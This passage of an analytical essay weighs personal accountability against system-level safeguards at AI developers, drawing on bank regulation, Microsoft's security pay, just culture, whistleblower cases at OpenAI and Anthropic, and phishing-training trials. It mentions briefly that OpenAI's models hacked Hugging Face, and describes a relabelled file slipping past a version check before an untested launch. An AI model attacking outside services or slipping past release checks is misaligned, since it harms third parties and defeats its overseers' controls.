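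The case closest to an AI launch involved TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. In 2018 TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system, but the move failed and locked many customers out. The PRA found that the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had not thought enough about whether he needed to investigate further before assuring the board that the main supplier was ready. That supplier had hired 85 subcontractors, according to The Stack's *ex-TSB CIO first IT leader fined under senior managers regime*. In 2023 Abarca paid a fine of £81,620. The bank's own fine was £48.65 million.

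Thompson's test of contribution and knowledge supports holding Abarca responsible because, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, he had the standing to demand better evidence and to tell the board to wait. A critic could still call him a moral crumple zone, since dozens of companies worked on the system and only one person was penalized. Thompson's test might support holding others responsible too.

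HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out the UK government's plans to remove the legal requirements to certify less senior staff each year, train staff in the conduct rules, and report breaches. Regulators could still set their own rules on all three. Large firms had complained of thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. Most respondents were firms and trade bodies that would save money, but a minority warned that the change could weaken accountability below the top level.

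After ten years of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the government is keeping personal duties for a small number of senior managers and loosening the yearly declarations about everyone below them. The first changes took effect in April 2026. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) closes one gap in accountability by extending the senior managers' conduct rules to people who fill a senior post temporarily. The larger changes need a new law, and the government introduced the bill in May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27*.

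A&O Shearman's *New UK regulatory landscape enforcement and supervision shift* reports that the FCA has been opening fewer enforcement cases, while both regulators more often ask senior managers to sign specific statements, for example that a problem has been fixed. These statements resemble the typed statement about test versions, except that the person signing can order the fix.

### Microsoft's security reviews

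Microsoft applied individual accountability to its whole workforce. In 2023, hackers linked to China used Microsoft's online service to break into email accounts at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate.

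Microsoft responded by linking pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July 2024 a third of the individual performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. In August the company made security a "core priority" for every employee. Staff had to describe in their performance reviews what they had done for security, and managers could consider this when deciding on promotions, pay rises and bonuses.

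The most visible penalty was a cut in the cash bonus of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for the year to June 2024. The board reduced it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million after he asked for a smaller one. His total pay still rose by 63 per cent, to about $79 million, mainly because of share awards.

Microsoft reported in April 2025 that 99 per cent of employees had completed its security courses and that 92 per cent of employees' everyday work accounts used a login method that resists phishing. The course figure measures attendance, and although the login figure measures real protection, a company can impose a login method without changing anyone's sense of responsibility. Microsoft had also assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its security programme, so even a clear fall in successful attacks would not show that the performance reviews had helped. The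 reports include figures for accounts, systems and courses, but not for how many employees lost or gained pay because of security.

There is little outside evidence about Microsoft's conduct. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through the company's SharePoint software, after its first fix for the flaw proved incomplete. One serious failure is weak evidence either way. The review board might have returned to check, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

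The reviews may have changed conduct in ways the published figures don't show. Nadella told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and an engineer could quote that to a manager who wanted to hurry. But performance reviews rely mostly on employees' accounts of their own work, so someone who writes well about security may score better than someone who quietly fixed a flaw. OpenAI's proposal to include safety in performance reviews would have the same problem.

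### Character and power

The philosopher Thilo Hagendorff makes perhaps the best argument for focusing on individuals at AI developers. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) begins, like Mittelstadt, with the weakness of unenforced principles. Adding rewards and punishments does not solve this problem, because people then attend to what the incentives cover and neglect the rest. They may also treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. When Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late.

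Hagendorff concludes that developers need people who care about a rule's purpose when the rule doesn't cover a case or is easy to evade. The paper proposes justice, honesty, responsibility and care as basic virtues. Two more, prudence and fortitude, help people notice their own biases and resist pressure from colleagues and bosses. On this view, people with a strong sense of responsibility counteract its diffusion across a group, because they act even when others could.

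The argument about evasion is persuasive. Software that compares version numbers will pass a file that somebody has relabelled, and a reviewer can ask only about problems that someone has made visible. Any safeguard needs some people who want it to work. But this doesn't show that a company can train enough of them, and *AI virtues* reports no trial in which its proposed measures made AI practitioners more virtuous or their products safer.

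An experiment that Hagendorff cites suggests that circumstances can overpower character. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 theology students to walk to another building to give a short talk, and placed a man slumped in a doorway on the way. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who were told they were late. Half the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped. The sample was small, but few experiments come closer to comparing the effects of moral instruction and a relaxed schedule. Hagendorff recommends reducing time pressure as well as cultivating virtue.

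The main objection to holding individuals accountable is that it often makes people responsible for outcomes they lack the power to change. An engineer who cannot postpone a launch, order a new test or see the training team's records can only object or comply. Punishing that engineer after an accident does not change what will happen at the next launch. Staff who expect to be punished this way have good reason to protect themselves with careful wording.

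Even junior staff have some power, since they can refuse to sign or contact the board, and an engineer who hides a known danger deserves blame. But how much a company can fairly expect of an engineer depends on what the engineer would risk by refusing and whether anyone would act on the refusal.

### The engineer's name on the report

Suppose the developer makes the engineer responsible for the safety report's accuracy. The engineer is then probably more likely to notice the mismatch on Monday evening and worry about it, which is better than having nobody responsible for the report.

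But the conditions for careful judgement are mostly missing. By the time the engineer sees the version numbers, the report is nearly finished and treats the test as valid. The manager obviously wants to hear that the old result still holds. Colleagues will remember whether the launch happened on time, and few will ask how the engineer decided. Someone in this position is likely to write a well-argued paragraph about why three weeks of training should make little difference, which would improve the documentation but leave the model untested.

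If the model later helps someone make a weapon, investigators will find the engineer's paragraph first. The release manager who left no spare days in the schedule and the team that kept training the model may not appear in the report.

### An executive's name on the report

A developer could name one executive, months in advance, who must personally approve each launch and explain the decision to an independent board committee. The executive could postpone a launch and pay for another test. The committee would ask which version the team tested, who confirmed it, and what result would have led the executive to wait. Expecting these questions would give the executive a reason to ask them before the launch.

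The weakness of this arrangement is that an executive approves many things and relies on what others report, as Abarca did. A nervous executive might also demand signed assurances from everybody below, including the engineer, and so pass the risk back down. The committee could limit this by asking what the executive checked directly and by not accepting a subordinate's signature as enough evidence. It should also set the executive's bonus independently of the launch date. Otherwise, the certain loss from a delay will still outweigh a small chance of trouble.

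Naming an accountable executive means the engineer no longer has to decide whether the old test is good enough or win an argument with the launch team. Once the engineer messages the executive and copies the committee, the executive cannot claim ignorance and must either postpone the launch or explain in writing why not. The engineer still has to be willing to send the message, knowing that it may embarrass a senior person who has influence over their career.

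## Blame, silence and speaking up

Whether the engineer sends that message depends partly on what happened to the last person who sent one. If managers blamed that person for the delay, the next engineer has good reason to keep quiet. Punishing people for mistakes may make them more careful, but it also makes them less willing to admit mistakes, so the company can't fix the problems they hide.

Suppose a tester realises a week after the launch that they ran the biological weapons test on the wrong copy of the model, and nobody else knows. The company will punish the tester for admitting the error, but there is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that anyone will find out otherwise. A tester who cared only about the personal consequences would keep quiet unless the punishment for hiding the error were more than ten times as bad as the punishment for admitting it. Few companies could arrange that,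 because the worst they can usually do is dismiss someone. Reducing the punishment for admitting an error is much easier.

Dismissing the tester would also leave the cause in place. If the tester chose the wrong copy because two files had almost the same name, the next tester will face the same two files.

### Just culture

The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea of a just culture in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In a just culture, people trust the organisation enough to report safety problems and know where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Reason opposed punishing every error, because most are honest mistakes that anybody might make, but he also opposed forgiving everything, because colleagues would think it unfair to excuse recklessness.

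James Reason suggested several questions for judging a case. Did the person mean to cause harm? Had they been drinking or taking drugs? Did they knowingly break a rule, and was the rule clear and workable? Would other people with the same training probably have done the same? If most testers would have picked the wrong file, the company should change the file names and not punish the tester. A tester who knew the file was an old copy and altered its date in the records deserves punishment.

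Asking what colleagues would have done can excuse too much. If everyone on the testing team skips the same check before a deadline, any one of them could truthfully say the others would have too. The fault then lies partly with the managers who let the habit develop, but investigators will find this only if they ask the same questions about managers.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that the hard question is who decides what was reckless. Recklessness is a judgement somebody makes afterwards, not a fact investigators find in the act, and that person usually has more power than the one being judged. A release manager who left no spare days in the schedule, for example, might benefit from calling the tester reckless. Knowing the outcome also distorts the judgement. In experiments by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), people thought worse of a surgeon's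 decision to operate if the patient had died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in either case.

The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, shows how much the response to an error depends on who judges it. In 2017 Vaught overrode a safeguard on a drug cabinet, missed several warnings and gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. The patient died. Vaught admitted the error immediately, and the hospital dismissed her. State health officials first decided not to act against her licence, then reversed that decision, and the nursing board revoked it in 2021. The next year a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and the judge gave her probation. Nursing organisations warned that the verdict would discourage other nurses from admitting mistakes.

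Dekker recommended deciding in advance who will judge, and including people who know the work. An AI developer could set up a panel of evaluators from other teams and exclude anyone responsible for the launch date.

### Hospitals, pilots and air traffic controllers

Some of the best-known evidence on blame and reporting comes from Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. She expected better teams to make fewer errors, but units whose nurses rated their managers and working relationships more highly had more recorded errors. The rate of recorded errors differed roughly tenfold between units.

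Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more willing to talk about errors. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then observed and interviewed staff in each unit. In some units, nurses treated errors as normal and discussed how to prevent them, while in others they said managers made them feel like defendants. The assistant's ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors.

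With only eight units, other explanations are possible, including that some of the open units really did make more mistakes. The researchers also checked patients' charts for errors, but mistakes that nurses never write down are hard to find that way. The study is better evidence that error counts can mislead than that openness makes patients safer. Similarly, a developer's breach reports could rise while actual breaches fall.

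Aviation has gone further than hospitals in protecting people who report. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

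The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports.

Pilots who report to NASA get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot filed a report within 10 days, broke the rule unintentionally and had no other violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and has recently received about 100,000 a year.

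Pilots sometimes file reports only to protect themselves from penalties, and NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how often a problem occurs. American flying has become much safer since 1976, when NASA began collecting the reports, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed. They clearly give the FAA information it would not otherwise receive.

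In 2001 Denmark began letting air traffic controllers report incidents confidentially and without punishment, and made it an offence not to report them. Naviair, the country's air traffic control service, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together, which allow a fairer comparison, rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Controllers are unlikely to have made three times as many errors in a year, so they had probably not been reporting most of them.

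Reporting also seems to be a good sign in ordinary companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) examined internal hotline records from more than 1,000 US companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in reports was associated with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and about 20 per cent lower settlement costs. Companies with active hotlines may have better managers, so the study can't show that the reports themselves reduced lawsuits or settlement costs.

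### The case against "no blame"

Some supporters of learning from errors think organisations have become too forgiving. The patient safety specialists Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that hospitals were using "no blame" to excuse doctors who ignored the rules. Their main example was handwashing, which many doctors neglected even after hospitals had trained them and installed gel dispensers. Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties for repeated lapses, such as a week's suspension, but only for practices backed by strong evidence, and only after hospitals had made those practices easy to follow and checked compliance fairly.

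This objection is stronger against "no blame" than against a just culture, which allows punishment. But a just culture can become a "no blame" one in practice if managers dislike confrontation or the person at fault is valuable to the company. For example, an executive who repeatedly approves launches based on outdated tests could call each approval a learning opportunity.

The hospital proposal would work well for version mismatches. The developer could first write a clear rule, then install software that warns staff when the versions differ, and only then penalise people who dismiss the warning without giving a reason. Punishing somebody for testing a model too gently would be harder, because evaluators disagree about how much effort is enough.

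### Legal protection for speaking up

Employees told to take personal responsibility for safety can raise a problem, refuse to take part or leave. They usually raise a problem first with a manager or through an internal channel, such as Anthropic's system for anonymous reports. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, makes some of these channels compulsory. METR's guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must let staff who manage risk report dangers anonymously. The developer must also give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken.

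California forbids retaliation against these staff if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report the danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. An older law protects all employees in California who report a suspected breach of any statute, which now includes SB 53. A large developer breaches SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published safety framework, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

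The engineer's protection on Monday evening may therefore depend on what the company has published. If the company promised in its framework to test the release version, launching on the old result would probably break the law, and the engineer could safely report it to the attorney general. California also forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to help break a statute, so the engineer could decline to sign. If the framework doesn't mention versions, the engineer would have to show reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger, which is difficult when nobody has run the new test.

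Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. They must also remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year. Since August 2026, the EU Whistleblowing Directive has given enforceable protection to staff whose contracts fall under EU law.

Anonymous channels and laws against retaliation do not make reporting safe. An anonymous report offers little protection if only three people knew about the problem. Managers can give another reason for dismissing someone, and the employee may spend years in court trying to prove the real one. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large US companies and found that 82 per cent of the named employees who exposed them said they had been dismissed, pushed out or given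 significantly different duties. The study covered cases that became public, so it probably leaves out people whose companies listened to them.

SB 53 also lists only a few people to whom risk staff can safely speak, and the list does not include journalists or independent evaluators such as METR. Yet outside evaluators can learn what is going wrong only if staff talk to them frankly.

### OpenAI's three dismissals

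On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had argued inside the company for keeping models' written reasoning readable, because it helps people notice when a model is misbehaving. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face.

The fullest account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. In September a news site published details of how OpenAI's latest model worked. The company suspected the three of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an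 encrypted app. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. They and Greenblatt deny leaking anything confidential.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It also mentioned a further breach of trust, which it did not describe, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the statement at length.

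The researchers gave differing accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak posted that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR and had put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI had complained that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was told the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

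Critics think OpenAI was punishing dissent. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which commits companies to working with outside auditors. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the explanations looked like pretexts because OpenAI gave each person a different, weak reason.

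OpenAI may have been right about the leak. Any company would want to protect its model designs, and Anthropic's agreement to give METR broad access also excludes those designs. Disappearing messages make an investigation harder, though Korbak called them standard security practice in Silicon Valley. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was right because it has not published its evidence.

The dismissals look bad by the standards of a just culture even if OpenAI's suspicions were correct. OpenAI investigated and judged the case itself and kept its detailed reasons private, so the remaining staff can't tell which behaviour was unacceptable and may avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable even if the company never intended it.

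Korbak has asked for written rules on how staff may communicate with auditors. Under such rules, OpenAI could still punish real leaks, and employees who used the approved channel would know they were safe. An outside reviewer could also examine the evidence confidentially and publish a conclusion.

In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. In April that year, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

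### A resignation in public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". The post soon had more than 115 million views. Axios reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company.

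Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon did not call the safety work fake, only inadequate for the pressure it is under. Whistleblower laws are little use for a complaint like this because it does not allege that anyone broke a rule.

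Some of his colleagues agreed with him publicly without having to resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

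Coxon's post had effects that internal objections rarely have. Senator Bernie Sanders backed him and promised legislation to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI research after he resigned. But Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. Coxon resigned days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, when people were ready to listen, so the next resignation cannot be expected to get the same attention.

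Others have left to keep working on safety from outside. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR and called on companies to disclose near-misses and submit to independent assessments. An outside evaluator can publish things that an employee cannot, but depends on companies for access. When OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another safety organisation, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

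### Objecting or leaving

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. His essay *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026) argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that staying has real advantages, such as better information and resources. Bengio has a stake in whether staff leave, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit AI developer, and says in the essay that it needs people like his readers.

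The best argument for leaving is that staying may help the company more than the public. A respected safety researcher makes a developer look responsible, improves its products and helps it recruit. Staying can also wear people down. Coxon told TIME, in an interview reprinted by The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that many colleagues shared his fears but had accepted the race as inevitable and focused on doing their own part safely.

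The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can complain or leave, and that those who care most about quality are often the first to go. The organisation then loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

Losing a few people who are willing to object can sharply reduce the chance that anyone does. As an invented example, suppose three people on a team of ten each have a 50 per cent chance of objecting to an outdated test, and the other seven each have a 5 per cent chance. If they decide independently, there is a 91 per cent chance that somebody objects. If someone with a 5 per cent chance of objecting replaces one of the three, that falls to 83 per cent. It falls to 69 per cent after two such replacements and 40 per cent after three. The loss grows with each departure, so it is most important to keep the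 last person likely to object.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained by August 2024 (*Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, The Decoder). He described people "individually giving up". The head count doesn't show that launches became riskier, and the company may have hired others, but it could not quickly replace people who knew its systems so well. David Robinson's resignation in 2026 was a similar loss.

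Kowaleski and colleagues found the same tendency among investment advisers, who were more likely to leave scandal-hit firms if they had studied more ethics. In finance this can help customers, who can follow careful advisers to better firms. The public can't avoid a reckless AI developer by choosing another, because an escaped model could attack anybody. If careful engineers all moved to the most careful company, that company would probably become safer, but the least careful one would become more dangerous.

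Staff can also threaten to leave together. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, 95 per cent of employees signed a letter demanding that he return and the board resign. He was back within days because the company could not function without its staff. But the threat also strengthened Altman's position, and several prominent safety staff did not sign the letter.

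In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against an AI contract with the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Wiblin thinks AI companies still respond to pressure because they fear that staff will decide they are "the bad guys". But petitions may have less influence on a launch, because staff rarely agree about whether a particular test was good enough and may have only hours to organise.

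An engineer who resigns the night before a launch will probably not stop it, since a manager can ask someone else to sign the report. The engineer has a better chance of stopping it by refusing to sign, writing down why and telling a reviewer outside the launch team, and would still be there to check the next model. Resigning makes more sense if the company ignores several such objections, because the engineer would then have little influence left to lose, and the written objections would give regulators something specific to investigate.

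## Training people compared with changing the system

An engineer can refuse to sign the safety report, or write to a reviewer, only after noticing that the version numbers differ. Software that compares the numbers before release would block the launch even if everyone was too busy to check. Specialists in workplace safety have long preferred protections like this because they keep working when people are tired, hurried or new to the job.

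### The hierarchy of controls

The hierarchy of controls ranks ways of dealing with a hazard, starting with those that depend least on how people behave. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health publishes a version with five levels. The table applies them to a workshop that cleans metal parts in a toxic solvent and to the developer with the outdated test.

| Level | In the workshop | At the AI developer |
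|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Change the product so that the parts need no cleaning | Finish training the model before the safety tests begin, so that no later version exists |
| Substitution | Switch to a harmless cleaning fluid | Release the older copy that the testers used |
| Engineering control | Enclose the tank and extract the fumes | Release software blocks any version without a matching test |
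| Administrative control | Train staff, post warnings and limit time near the tank | Train engineers, write a testing rule and require a typed statement |
| Personal protective equipment | Give staff respirators and gloves | No close equivalent, since most of the people at risk work elsewhere |

Training belongs to the fourth level of the hierarchy of controls, along with rules, warnings and pledges. Enclosing a tank once protects workers on every later shift, but training depends on each worker doing the right thing every time.

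*Unsafe at any AUC* quotes advice from 1915 to design machines so that a safe act becomes "mechanically necessary" before the operator can carry on. Factory owners and machine designers had been blaming injuries on workers who misused the equipment.

The higher levels often cost more at the start, which tempts companies to skip them. Ending training early might leave the developer with a weaker model, and releasing the tested copy would lose three weeks of improvements. The version check would take perhaps a few hours of programming. The developer still has to rely on rules, reviewers and skill for matters that software can't easily check.

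### Individual-level and system-level remedies

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein drew a similar distinction in public policy in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). Individual-level ("i-frame") remedies try to get people to behave better within the existing rules, while system-level ("s-frame") remedies change the rules, prices or institutions. For climate change, a calculator that shows households their carbon footprint is an individual-level remedy and a carbon tax is a system-level one. Chater and Loewenstein point out that the oil company BP helped popularise the carbon footprint.

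Nick Chater and George Loewenstein had both worked on individual-level remedies for years, and they concluded that their field had relied on them too much. These remedies usually had small effects, and companies that wanted to avoid regulation had reason to promote them. The remedies could also weaken support for larger changes. In experiments that Loewenstein published with David Hagmann and Emily Ho in 2019, people became less willing to support a carbon tax when they heard about a plan to nudge households towards green electricity. Explaining how little the nudge would achieve reduced this effect.

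A board that has just paid for a safety course might likewise feel less need for an independent reviewer. That is a guess, since the experiments were about taxes, but a board could guard against this effect by asking how much difference the course is likely to make.

Critics replied that the two levels do not compete, because a system-level measure needs public support and has to suit the way people behave. Some remedies also have features of both. When an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out, each person can still choose, but the scheme also helps those who never think about it, much as a structural measure would.

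### Workplace accidents

The broadest comparison of training with other remedies comes from occupational safety. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviews 100 studies of 120 attempts to prevent accidents. Each study had to measure injuries or a relevant substitute for them, so higher test scores alone could not count as success for a course.

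Measures aimed at a group or a whole organisation prevented more accidents than measures aimed at individuals. Engineering controls worked best, particularly when nobody at the workplace had to decide to use them, as with a guard built into a saw rather than one the operator must fetch and attach. Combinations of measures had moderate to strong effects, especially if they included an engineering control. Laws and inspections had smaller effects but reach so many workplaces that they could still prevent many injuries. Attempts to improve the safety climate, meaning staff's shared sense of how much safety matters, had modest effects over short periods.

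Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that training is not effective "in the absence of other efforts", but cautioned that workers still need it. The weaker programmes often used general safety training to try to prevent every kind of injury, without addressing a particular hazard. Results from the survey of managers at a European multinational also favoured specific courses over general ones.

Only about a third of the studies in the review were of high quality, its search ended in July 2015, and it found little evidence on training. Few studies directly compared a machine guard with a training course, so the ranking rests largely on comparisons between different workplaces. Some employers may also choose training because their hazard has no engineering solution, in which case training is used on the harder problems.

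Engineers know how a factory saw injures people, so they can decide where to put the guard, but a new AI model may have abilities that nobody expected. On the other hand, factory workers have a personal reason to avoid losing a finger, while the harm from a badly tested model would fall mostly on people outside the company. Measures that don't rely on staff motivation may therefore matter more at an AI developer than in a factory.

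### Giving someone the job

Machine guards are a poor model for problems that involve judging people, such as increasing diversity in management. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared ways to increase it. They surveyed 708 US workplaces about their diversity programmes and matched the answers with the workforce figures that employers had sent to the federal government between 1971 and 2002.

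Some employers tried to reduce managers' bias through diversity training and performance evaluations. Others tried to reduce the isolation of women and minority staff through mentoring and networking. Employers could also assign responsibility for increasing diversity, by adopting a plan with targets, appointing specialist staff or setting up a committee. Training and evaluations did least to raise the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management, and mentoring and networking had modest effects. Assigning responsibility led to the broadest increases, and employers that did so also got better results from the other measures.

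Kalev and colleagues argued that when no one in particular is responsible for a goal, managers tend to put their other work first. A committee can ask a department why it has promoted no women and ask again the next year, whereas a course has no follow-up after it ends.

The study was observational. Tracking the same workplaces over time controls for fixed differences between them, but a new chief executive might set up a committee and promote more women for the same reason. Promotions are also easier to count than decisions to take a safety problem seriously. Still, the result supports giving a few people the time and authority to pursue version mismatches, which is different from telling a thousand engineers that safety is their responsibility.

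### The phishing trials

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or typing their password into a fake website. Many companies send their staff harmless imitations and show a training page to anyone who clicks. The software records every click, so researchers can measure how thousands of people behave without having to ask them.

UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, ran one of the most thorough trials of phishing training over eight months in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports that the centre randomly assigned more than 19,500 staff to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message after clicking on a phishing email. Trained staff clicked on later phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

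The wording of a phishing email affected whether staff clicked far more than the training did. Fewer than 2 per cent clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with nearly 31 per cent for one about holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56 per cent of staff had clicked at least once, and an attacker needs only one person to click.

Staff also had to take a security course every year. Those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. Because the course was compulsory, the trial couldn't rule out a small permanent benefit, but it showed no sign of the temporary benefit one would expect from a reminder.

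More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of the sessions. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click later. This may be because they were more conscientious. But people who finished an ordinary page of text did no better than those who left it early, which is some evidence that the interactive lesson helped.

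An earlier trial found that a training page can do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for a fake email. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, while the other half took 2,155. Of the people who remembered the page, 43 per cent said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought that the company had caught a real attack and would catch the next one.

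The company also tested warnings above its fake emails. Employees who saw no warning took 2,994 dangerous actions, those who saw a short warning took 998, and those who saw a detailed one took 893. A warning still relies on the reader, but it appears at the moment of decision, like a typed statement just above a signature. The benefit outside the trial might be smaller, because the company put these warnings only on its fake emails and some staff may have learned that a warning meant an exercise.

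Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, studied why training sometimes helps. They sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. A message that only warned of consequences for falling for another one worked as well as a page of advice, and rewards for reporting made no observable difference. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from the reminder. Park's study of ordinary compliance courses suggested the same.

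*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested lectures and interactive exercises with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. Neither significantly changed how often people clicked on phishing emails or reported them. But the firm had to train nearly everybody to meet compliance rules, so the untrained group had only 462 people. With about 10 per cent of people clicking, a trial with groups of these sizes would reliably detect only a difference of around four percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

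*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns of fake emails among 19,341 university staff. Staff who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else. The researchers found that most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or computer skills, rather than an effect of the earlier click. They suggest technical safeguards alongside sustained attention to the people most at risk.

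### Passwords that thieves cannot use

Among defenses against phishing, physical security keys are the most like a guard on a machine. The employee logs in with a small device that checks the website's address. If the address is wrong, the device won't produce a login that works on the real site, however convincing the fake looks.

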